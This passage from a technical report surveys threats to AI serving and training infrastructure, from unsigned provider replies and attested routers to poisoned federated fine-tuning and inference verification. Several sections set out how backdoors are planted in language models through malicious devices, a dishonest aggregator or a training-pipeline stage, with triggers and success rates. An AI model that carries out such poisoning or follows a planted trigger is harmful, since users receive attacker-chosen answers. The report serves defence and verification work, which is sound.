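No major provider appears to sign its text and tool calls yet. Liu and colleagues knew of none that did in April 2026, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised in October, still describes such signatures as not yet introduced. According to Airia's *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*, OpenAI does not sign its replies, and Anthropic signs its models' extended reasoning blocks but not their text or tool calls.

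Watermarks and content credentials do not fill this gap, because they concern where an output came from, not whether a reply reached the user unchanged. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a model's output, and content credentials are signed notes about the origin and editing of a media file. A text watermark could survive a change to a single number, and Cai and colleagues note that a provider may use the same watermark for several models.

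### A router sealed in hardware

AEGIS, an attested router built by Xie and colleagues, needs no cooperation from the provider. A small program inside a trusted execution environment receives the user's encrypted connection and passes requests and replies on unchanged. The operator's ordinary software runs outside that environment to handle accounts and billing, and has access only to encrypted traffic and usage figures. The protected program contains a fixed list of permitted destinations, so the operator cannot redirect a question to its own server.

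The tablet checks the attestation before it sends anything. If the check fails, the question never leaves the device. Checking only after the reply arrives would be too late to protect a password in the question, because the router would already have seen it.

The part of the program that handles readable text has 851 lines of code, few enough for a customer to review. To test whether a review would catch faults, the researchers planted ten in the code, one at a time. One coding agent found eight and another found all ten. An operator who hid a fault well might still get it past a reviewer.

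AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same program without the sealed hardware added 3.7 milliseconds, so the hardware accounted for the other 2.0. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, such as one with large images.

The design has several stated exclusions:

- It assumes that the provider and its model are honest, so it can't detect a provider that substitutes a model.
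- It does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or leaks through the processor's timing and shared components.
- The operator still sees the size and timing of messages. Other researchers have reconstructed text from this information when a reply arrives token by token.
- The operator still chooses among the approved providers and can refuse service.

AEGIS also cannot translate between providers' formats, a convenience many routers offer. It protects customers only if their operator installs it, and a dishonest reseller has no reason to do so.

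The table compares the remedies, including the simplest one, which is to connect to the provider directly.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Altered tool calls | Altered text | Copied secrets | Model substituted by the router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate or reviewer | Contractor | Stops some | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| sign-c | Provider and contractor | Detects | No protection | Only with its optional encryption | Detects for signed tool calls, if the substitute lacks the expected key |
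| AEGIS | Router operator and contractor | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Direct connection | Contractor | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |

The factory assistant would lose little by connecting directly to the provider without the router's conveniences, because it uses one cloud model for occasional hard questions. A contractor in a country that the provider doesn't serve may not be able to connect directly.

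## Training and running one model across many machines

A direct connection removes the router, but the model may still run on many machines, as in split inference. Many devices may also have trained it together, as in federated learning. The table shows what each participant handles and could falsify.

| Participant | Receives | Sends | Could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device in federated learning | The current shared model | Its own trained version | Its training data or the result |
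| Server in federated learning | Every device's result | The combined model | The combined model |
| First machine in split inference | The user's text | Activations | The question |
| Middle machine | Activations | Activations | Its layers' results |
| Last machine | Activations | The next token | The answer |

### Averaging the updates

Suppose ten factories want to adapt the maintenance assistant to their own work orders without showing each other the documents. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes the usual method, in which only a LoRA adapter travels between the factories and the server:

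1. The server sends the current adapter to the devices.
2. Each device trains it on its own examples and leaves the base weights alone.
3. The devices send their adapters back.
4. The server averages them and starts the next round.

The averaging rule is:

θ′ = θ + Σ wᵢΔᵢ, with wᵢ = nᵢ / Σ nⱼ

Here θ is the shared adapter, Δᵢ is the change device i made to it, and nᵢ is the number of examples the device trained on. A device can gain influence by overstating nᵢ or exaggerating Δᵢ. Among ten devices with equal weights, multiplying a change by ten cancels out the averaging. Wingarz and colleagues cite work in which a single participant poisoned a model in one round, although the model slowly recovers once such an attack stops. An attacker can also register many fake devices, which need no training data.

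Some servers replace the mean with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median or a trimmed mean. The median is the middle value, and a trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging. The table shows an example in which five devices each send one number and the trimmed mean drops one value at each end.

| Case | Numbers sent | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
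|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One extreme value | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 21.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two extreme values | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 21.2, 21.2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| The device with 0.8 sends 1.2 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

One extreme value moves the mean from 1.0 to 5.0 but doesn't affect the median or trimmed mean. In the last row, the false value is within the honest range and moves the median and trimmed mean slightly more than it moves the mean.

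These methods did little against attacks on a language model. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) had ten devices fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B together for 100 rounds, with the malicious devices training on harmful answers. Another model rated the safety of the result. The score was 75.8 out of 100 with no malicious devices and 20.8 with two. With three, it was 14.8 under plain averaging, 11.4 with a trimmed mean and 20.6 with Multi-Krum, which averages only the updates closest to their neighbors. The score on a general test of answer quality rose slightly, so that test did not reveal the attack.

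This may be partly because the server picked three of the ten devices at random in each round. If three of the ten are malicious, at least two of the three chosen devices will be malicious in 22 of the 120 possible combinations, or about 18% of rounds. A median or trimmed mean cannot help in those rounds.

Tao and colleagues did better with a small classifier trained on examples of honest and malicious updates. The server gave suspicious updates less weight, and the safety score recovered to between 66.0 and 77.1, depending on the version. But the devices have to start training from the same random seed that the researchers used for the classifier, and a classifier made for one base model may not work on another. The classifier was also trained on the same datasets used for the attacks, so the test doesn't measure how well it would recognize unfamiliar ones. In the most effective version,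 each device trains an extra copy of the adapter for inspection, which doubles the graphics memory needed, and a malicious device could presumably falsify this copy too.

### Honest devices with unusual data

If ten factories train a shared model on their pump data, and nine pump coolant while the tenth pumps seawater, the tenth will send an unusual update because its pumps corrode differently. A defence that discards outliers may discard what the other factories could have learned from that update. It may also miss malicious devices, which can send updates that look ordinary.

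In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with ten devices, up to four of them malicious, and a backdoor that makes the model's answers negative. Two older defences, FLAME and FreqFed, caught less than a quarter of the malicious devices on average and wrongly excluded about half of the honest ones. With four malicious devices, filtering with error rates like these raises the malicious share of updates from 40% to just over 50%.

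Their own defence relies on malicious devices pursuing the same goal, which makes their updates resemble each other more than honest ones do. The server compares the directions of all updates and links any two with a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each device by its position in the resulting network and excludes those whose positions differ from the majority's. This caught 95.5% of malicious devices and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. In the same task, the backdoor worked in 7–92% of triggered tests under plain averaging, depending on the model and attack, and in at most 4% with the defence.

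Very uneven data lowered the detection rate to 85% on average. For one attack, the rate fell to 56%, and the server also excluded 15% of honest devices. An attacker who knows the detection rule could also try to make the malicious updates less alike.

The researchers also tried adding enough random noise to the updates to hide any single device's contribution. This blocked the backdoor completely, but it also made the model's output nonsensical.

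Poisoned data can also come from honest devices, for example if several factories download the same contaminated dataset. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) spread poisoned examples evenly over ten honest devices. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the model gave the attacker's chosen output in 93% to nearly 100% of triggered tests. When 2% were poisoned, the rate was still above 70%.

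In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FreqFed and Krum, a relative of Multi-Krum, kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the devices held poisoned data. Beyond that, they failed because most updates were poisoned and so looked normal. FreqFed's success below that threshold seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found it nearly useless with at most 40% malicious devices. The data may explain the difference, since it was similar on all devices in Zhao and colleagues' tests but uneven in Chen and colleagues'. The attacks and models also differed.

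### What the server can read and change

The server never receives the factories' documents, but it can partly reconstruct them from the updates. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai et al., 2026) shows how a dishonest server could use this to plant an advertisement. The server recovers words from the updates, has another language model turn them into complete examples, and adds a trigger and a recommendation, such as for a particular clinic, to some of them. After the last round, it trains the combined model on these examples and sends it out, so no honest updates follow that could weaken the backdoor.

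The attack worked almost every time and required reconstructing only 5–20% of the updates. The server needs the reconstruction because poisoning works less well with data that doesn't match the clients' own. On medical questions, poisoning with invented examples worked 93% of the time but lowered the quality of ordinary answers from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. With a public medical dataset, it worked only 32% of the time and quality fell to 5.8. With the clients' real data, it worked 95% of the time and quality stayed at 7.5.

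Secure aggregation can hide individual updates from the server. In a simple version, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the random numbers cancel out when the server adds the updates together.

Secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates. In the example with one extreme value, the server would receive only the sum of the five numbers, 25. It could calculate the mean, 5.0, but not the median, and could not distinguish a case where one device sent 21.2 from one where five honest devices each sent 5.0. Chen and colleagues' method also requires access to individual updates in order to compare them. Secure aggregation should make Zhu and colleagues' reconstruction harder, but a dishonest server could still change the combined model before sending it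 out.

### One dishonest stage in a training pipeline

Machines can also split a model's layers among themselves during training, passing activations forward and gradients back. Unless several groups of machines train copies of the model in parallel, each machine holds the only copy of its layers, so there may be no other updates to compare with its own.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a one-billion-parameter Llama model among four machines, one of them malicious. The malicious machine held the second quarter of the layers and never received any readable text. Before the shared training, its operator made a backdoored copy of the model, changing only those layers. During the training, the machine added the difference between the backdoored and original layers to its weights in ten small steps.

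With the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests, compared with 20% for a model trained without the attack. After further safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of them. Adding the whole difference at once was less effective, because the safety training then removed the backdoor. The other participants would have had little reason to suspect an attack, since the model learned its intended task, answering questions about finance, almost as well as it would have without one. An earlier attack, in which a machine reversed the signs of its activations, was easier to notice because it damaged the whole model.

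The attacker has to know the base model and which layers the machine will hold. The experiment also used a small model and only one way of dividing it.

### Running one model in pieces

In split inference, a middle machine k receives activations xₖ₋₁, applies its layers fₖ and should send:

xₖ = fₖ(xₖ₋₁)

A dishonest machine can send xₖ + v instead of xₖ, where v is an arbitrary change. The later machines then compute correctly from false input, so inspecting their work would reveal no error. A large random v turns the answer into gibberish, while a small, well-chosen v could change what the answer says but leave it fluent.

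Whoever runs the middle machine can also try to recover the question from the numbers it receives, called activations. In a typical language model, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. If that person also has the earlier layers, which are public for an open model, they can guess the question one token at a time and check which guess reproduces the activations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token question would take at most a million guesses. Rounding differences and added noise make matching harder. Encrypting the connections doesn't help, because each machine has to decrypt the activations to use them.

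### Choosing machines by their record

A user's device can try to avoid bad machines by looking at how they have performed before. Nguyen and Elmroth (2026), in *Trust-Aware Routing for Distributed Generative AI Inference at the Edge*, built a system called G-TRAC for this purpose. A central coordinator gives every machine a trust score r between 0 and 1. When a request succeeds, each machine on its route gains 0.03. When it fails, the machine responsible loses 0.2. The user's device chooses a route as follows:

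1. It excludes machines that are offline or have a trust score below a floor, which was 0.96 in the tests.
2. It gives each remaining machine a cost: its expected delay plus (1 − r) × 25 seconds, the time lost if a request gets stuck.
3. It finds the cheapest chain that covers all the layers, using a standard shortest-path algorithm.
4. If a machine fails, it replaces that machine and tries once more.

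If r were a machine's true probability of success, and machines failed independently, a route of K machines, each with r at or above the floor τ, would succeed with probability at least τᴷ. With a floor of 0.96, this lower bound is 85% for four machines and 61% for twelve. Raising it to 95% for twelve machines would require a floor of 0.9957.

But the score is not a measured probability. A machine that fails 10% of its requests gains 0.007 per request on average (0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.2), so its score tends to rise as long as it keeps receiving requests.

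Nguyen and Elmroth tested the system with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters. They used 12 physical machines, including two phones, to simulate 336 machines. Some of the simulated machines were fast but failed 20–35% of requests, while others were slow and reliable. The table shows results for 50-token answers, with 100 requests for each method.

| How the device chose machines | Requests completed | Average time per token |
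|---|---|---|
| Shortest delay | Under 20% | 3.5 seconds |
| At random | Under 15% | 4.8 seconds |
| Highest trust | 100% | 4.4 seconds |
| G-TRAC | Slightly under 100% | 2.4 seconds |

G-TRAC was nearly as reliable as choosing routes by trust alone and much faster, but a 50-token answer still took about two minutes. These response times cover only completed requests. Choosing a route took less than 10 milliseconds even with 1,000 machines.

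The tests covered unreliable machines but not malicious ones: failing machines stalled, and none returned false activations. A machine that quickly returns falsified results still completes the request, so its trust score rises by 0.03 each time and it soon looks highly trustworthy. Detecting it requires a way to check the computation itself.

### How exposure grows with the number of machines

If each of n machines is compromised independently with probability p, the chance that a route contains no compromised machine is:

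P(clean) = (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so a route could have four machines with nine layers each, twelve with three each, or at most 36 with one each.

| Machines on the route | Clean route if p = 1% | Clean route if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 81.5% |
| 12 | 88.6% | 54.0% |
| 36 | 69.6% | 15.8% |

The risk also depends on whether the route changes between questions. If the tablet picks four new machines from a large pool for each of 20 questions, and p is 1%, the chance that at least one question passes through a compromised machine is 55% (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). With one fixed route, the chance is 3.9%, but a compromised machine on that route could read or alter all 20 answers.

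The formula does not hold when machines share software. Suppose the 1% risk comes entirely from one library they all use. A route of any length is then clean 99% of the time, but the other 1% of the time every machine is compromised, so there is no clean route to switch to. The malicious versions of LiteLLM created this kind of shared risk for API routers.

Shared software is especially dangerous for defences that assume an honest majority. If ten devices each have an independent 1% chance of compromise, the chance that six or more are compromised is about one in five billion. If they all depend on the same library for their security, the chance is one in 100. Nguyen and Elmroth acknowledge that shared infrastructure can make failures coincide, but assume independence to keep the calculation manageable.

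### Other customers on the same graphics processor

A machine can also return wrong results because another customer has corrupted its memory. Cloud providers sometimes let several customers share a graphics processor (GPU). In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from neighboring rows and flips bits there, even if those rows hold another customer's data.

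*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. The attack produced only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory it targeted, but one flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56–80%. One flip can have such a large effect because, in the 16-bit format these models used, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can multiply a weight by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768.

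The attacker needed only permission to run ordinary programs on the same card, but error-correcting memory had to be off. Such memory stores extra bits so that the card can repair one flipped bit in a small block, or detect two flipped bits. NVIDIA recommended turning error correction on.

Three attacks reported in April 2026 went beyond damaging a model. According to The Hacker News (2026), one, GPUBreach, corrupts the tables that control which memory a program may use, then exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the whole computer. An attacker who controls the computer can change any model on it. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found most of the 25 GDDR6 graphics cards they tested were vulnerable, but had not managed to compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory. A setting that limits the card's access to the computer's main memory can block the other two attacks,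 GDDRHammer and GeForge, but GPUBreach works even with it on.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that error correction is not enough either. The researchers flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 in the first attack. These included 387 cases of two flips in the same block and two cases of three, which error correction can miss entirely. With error correction on, an A6000 crashed about once an hour, and the researchers still took control of the computer. Error correction does stop the earlier attacks, but the cloud provider that supplied three of the four cards didn't let customers turn it on.

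Flipped bits can cause harm without crashing anything or ruining the model. Many servers process an application's opening instructions once and keep the intermediate results in memory for every later request. For the maintenance assistant, the opening instructions would be the contractor's. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to simulate single bit flips in these stored results for the model Qwen3-8B. The table shows the effect of a moderate change to one number, averaged over 30 positions.

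| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% |

Most changed answers to programming and multiple-choice questions were still correct. Ordinary differences in how the server groups requests also made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, so the flip's extra effect there is smaller than 3.8%. But one flip affects every request that reads the block until the server replaces it. In a separate test with instructions not to give medical advice, 11 of the 30 flips led the model to make a medical claim after refusing as required.

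The wrong answers mostly looked like ordinary mistakes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the stored blocks for changes instead of monitoring the answers. The signature on a model file doesn't help here, because the memory changes after the server has loaded the file. The simulation assumes that an attacker can choose which bit of a number to flip, which is harder on real hardware. A provider can avoid attacks between customers by giving each one a whole card.

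## Checking computation done on other people's hardware

A machine running part of a split model can pass on false activations, and a cloud provider can secretly substitute a cheaper model. Repeating the computation and comparing the results can help detect either, but a mismatch alone doesn't prove cheating, because two machines that run the same computation correctly often get slightly different results.

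### Why honest machines disagree

Models mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The hardware rounds as it adds, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three 16-bit numbers:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The bracket in the lower line should equal −65,503. But 16-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

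A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its design and software. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA cards and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The order can also change on a single machine, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size affects how the software divides the work.

These rounding differences rarely matter, but occasionally one changes a word. A model gives every possible next token a score. If "check" scores 14.002 and "reset" scores 14.001, a rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse their order. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers diverge from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

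### Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

Most services also choose tokens partly at random, which makes answers differ even more. Karvonen and colleagues remove this source of variation by giving the provider and the verifier the same random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. A common sampling method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

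zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. The check works as follows:

1. The provider answers with the agreed model, settings and seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.
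3. At each position, the verifier finds the token it would have chosen and subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for its own. If the tokens are the same, the gap is zero.
4. It averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest machines produce.

Suppose the trusted copy gives "relay" a total of 5.3 and "motor" 5.1, but the provider wrote "motor". The gap is 0.2. One gap is weak evidence, but frequent gaps suggest that the provider ran something else.

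Machines that ran the model as claimed produced the same token more than 98% of the time. When a provider served a 4-bit copy instead of the 16-bit model, the method detected it within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Cai and colleagues had found that classifiers trained on the text alone did no better than chance at detecting this kind of substitution.

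Smaller changes take more text to detect, because even a wrongly configured model often picks the same token as the correct one more than 95% of the time. When the provider's only change was to compress the intermediate results it keeps in memory to 8 bits, the verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect it.

The check is less sensitive when it has to work across different types of hardware. The researchers pooled results from different GPU types and setups to define what counts as honest computation. The method still caught 4-bit copies within a few thousand tokens, but for one Qwen model it could no longer detect from the average gap that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

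The check adds no computation for the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, so customers of closed models cannot use it. The provider must also let customers set the seed, unless random sampling is switched off. Anyone can therefore already test a company that hosts an open model by switching off random sampling, but a dishonest host could use the right model only for those requests.

The result applies to a batch of tokens, not to any one answer. A changed overload setting would alter only a token or two among thousands, so it would hardly affect the average. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a more sensitive version, in which the provider sends compressed activations with each answer. This version detected 4-bit quantization after two tokens. However, matching activations show only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write a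 false answer, run it through the genuine model and send valid activations. The cost would deter a provider trying to save money on computing, but not one that wants to plant a particular answer.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that nearly all the rounding differences that Karvonen and colleagues treat as noise are predictable. Repeated runs on NVIDIA cards under the same conditions gave results that were identical to the last bit. The only exception was some software for integer-quantized models, because its parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

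To make its answers reproducible, a provider has to record:

- the exact type of GPU
- the weights, in the quantized form it used
- how it divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions and any custom code
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the batch size keeps changing while the service runs, and recording it takes one number per step.

A verifier can then repeat the computation on the same type of GPU, or imitate that GPU on an ordinary processor. Cankaya built an emulator that copies the GPU's order of additions, internal rounding and approximations of functions such as exponentials. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the emulator's output matched every value in one kind of layer on four types of GPU. In the more complicated attention layers, it matched all 71 million values for a 4,000-token text. Badash and colleagues also used ordinary processors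 to reproduce exactly how three generations of NVIDIA GPU perform matrix multiplication, the main operation in a model.

Requiring an exact match leaves a cheater no tolerance to exploit. The provider stores a hash of one late activation for each request, and the verifier recomputes it for a random sample of requests. The chance of detection follows the same formula as for spot checks on a quantized file. If the provider falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would occupy about three server processors for a day. The overhead of emulating the GPU raises this to 30 or more.

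If a provider altered only one answer in a million, however, the same 3,200 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. A contractor who already suspects a particular answer can instead have the verifier recompute that one.

Cankaya's emulator covers only NVIDIA hardware and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most of the largest models are of this type. Providers can avoid emulation by standardizing their equipment. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which each request fixes the GPU type, driver and software, so that an honest rerun produces the same bytes. The provider then can't run the request on a different type of GPU, even if one is free.

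### Tolerances for each operation

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, let providers use different hardware and accept small differences, but set a separate limit for each operation in the model. Their system checks an answer in detail only if somebody disputes it:

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, along with a tolerance for each operation. To set the tolerances, the researchers ran each model on four types of GPU and tripled the largest differences they measured.
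2. The provider answers, publishes a hash that covers the question and the answer, and puts down a deposit.
3. Anyone may repeat the computation within a set period and open a dispute if the results differ too much.
4. The provider splits the computation into parts and commits to the output of each. The challenger picks the earliest part whose output is outside the tolerance. They split that part again and continue until one operation remains.
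5. A referee checks that operation, and the party in the wrong loses money.

When each round split the computation into two parts, disputes over models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations took 11 to 13 rounds. The same search could identify a dishonest machine in split inference if every machine had committed to its output.

The referee can use a limit that follows from the rules of arithmetic. For a sum of n numbers xᵢ, where each rounding changes a result by at most a fraction u:

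error ≤ γ × Σ|xᵢ|, with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, so for 4,096 numbers of size 1 the error can be as large as 1.0. Real errors are much smaller, because upward and downward roundings mostly cancel out. If the roundings are independent, the error stays below about 0.06 with a probability of at least 99.93%. In language models, the differences that Yao and colleagues measured between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

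Limits that loose give an attacker some room. The researchers simulated a provider that knows the limits and adjusts intermediate results to make the model choose a different token. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, this worked in up to 2.4% of attempts when only the theoretical limits applied, even in their tighter, probabilistic form. The attack never worked against the measured tolerances, which also caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. So when the theoretical limit doesn't settle a dispute, a committee votes using the measured tolerances, which works only if most members are honest.

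New hardware or software can require recalibration, and without it honest parties may end up in a dispute. The parties can agree in advance on a rule for breaking ties between tokens with nearly equal scores.

The system added 0.3% to the response time of the Qwen model. A dispute required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model. However, the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and the 0.3% does not include the slowdown from giving up the faster 16-bit formats that many services use.

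Someone has to recheck enough answers for the deposit to deter cheating. If a cheater is caught with probability d, the penalty must be more than the money saved by cheating, divided by d. At a 5% detection rate, that is 20 times the saving. A saboteur who wants the technician to burn out a motor may accept the penalty, because saving money isn't the goal. The technician may also reset the relay before the dispute period ends.

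### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

These three methods require someone to run the model again. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can instead convince a customer that a committed model produced an answer, without revealing the weights. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. The provider converts the model to integer arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine, and publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights.
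2. It answers the question and records the intermediate results.
3. It proves that these results fit together. For the long sums in matrix multiplication, a method called sumcheck uses random challenges to reduce a claim about 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12. For functions such as exponentials, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.
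4. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the question and the answer.

Proving that a model's answer was computed correctly takes far more work than computing the answer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that GPUs are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits and have to account for every intermediate value. According to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*, running one 16,384-token text through a 32-billion-parameter model produces about 600 billion intermediate values.

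Proving has nevertheless become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The table shows reported results for four systems, each on a single GPU.

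| System | Model | GPU | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 141 MB |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | H100 | About 110 | 19 MB |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because the hardware, text lengths and security levels differ. FlashProve's model also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Attestable's figures come from its own blog, and it has not published its code.

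Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving may be acceptable for an occasional audit or an important decision, but it is expensive to do for every question.

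A proof covers only what its formal statement includes. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, and by default each proof checks only the token that follows the text. It can also check every token of a reply, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that this made no measurable difference to its speed. But it does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes the check. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stops, but it doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so Sable suits open models.

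The conversion to integers also changes the model. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the choices of FlashProve's integer model at every token. A provider therefore has to serve the integer version rather than add proofs to its existing service. In Sable, the integer version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two newer Qwen models lost no more than 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the practical loss may be small. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to prove ordinary floating-point serving directly by allowing for the rounding in each operation.

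Mistakes in the software could also undermine a proof. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant to verify the mathematics of FlashProve, but not the fast program that customers would use to check proofs. That program agreed with a slower, formally verified one on every test proof.

### Sealed hardware and physical attacks

Trusted execution environments add much less overhead. Some server GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have a confidential mode that works with a protected virtual machine on the CPU. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data that passes between them, and both support remote attestation. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, a 2024 benchmark study, found that this mode slowed typical language model requests by less than 7% and had almost no effect on large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU.

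The signed statements cover both the software and the GPU's protection mode. In EigenAI, for example, the machines that rerun disputed requests must present a signed statement before they receive the key to the customer's data. Such a statement identifies the model's weights only if the software package includes them or checks their hash when it loads them.

Attestation can be trusted only if the chip's signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's DDR5 memory and its circuit board and records the traffic. The Intel and AMD processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text, so the researchers could recover secret keys by comparing encrypted values. These included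 keys that sign attestation statements on fully updated Intel machines, which let them forge such statements. They also showed that an attacker could defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and run AI workloads with no protection.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. The attack requires physical access and control of the server's system software. An outsider would struggle to get either in a guarded data centre, but the machine's owner already has both. Attestation is therefore more convincing from a large cloud company that restricts access to its servers than from a stranger who rents out a GPU at home.

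### Choosing a check

| Method | Works across unlike hardware? | Who needs the weights besides the provider? | Extra cost | What can go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared random seed (DiFR) | Yes, but less sensitive | Verifier | One fast pass per checked answer | A change to a single answer; small changes in settings |
| Exact reproduction | Yes, for GPUs that the emulator covers | Verifier | Almost none for the provider; slow emulation for the verifier | Cheating in answers outside the sample |
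| Tolerances and disputes (TAO) | Yes, after calibration | Challenger and any committee | 0.3% longer response time, plus reruns and disputes | Answers nobody reruns; changes within the tolerance |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, with an integer model | Nobody | About 40 to 95 times the computing time | Anything outside the proved statement, such as sampling in FlashProve |
| Trusted execution environment | Only on chips with this feature | Nobody | Under 7% in 2024 tests on H100-generation GPUs | Forged statements after a physical attack |

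For an open model on rented machines, the contractor can combine a routine check that takes little compute with an exact rerun of any answer that looks wrong. If the provider keeps its weights secret, the contractor can check the computation only through proofs or attestation, unless an auditor has access to the weights. Proofs and attestation both require the provider's cooperation.

A poisoned model passes all of these checks if the provider runs it correctly. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained would issue the attacker's command on the verifier's machine just as they do on the provider's, and a cryptographic proof would confirm that the command came from the committed weights. A false service note in the prompt would pass the checks for the same reason.

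## Defences that fit on small devices

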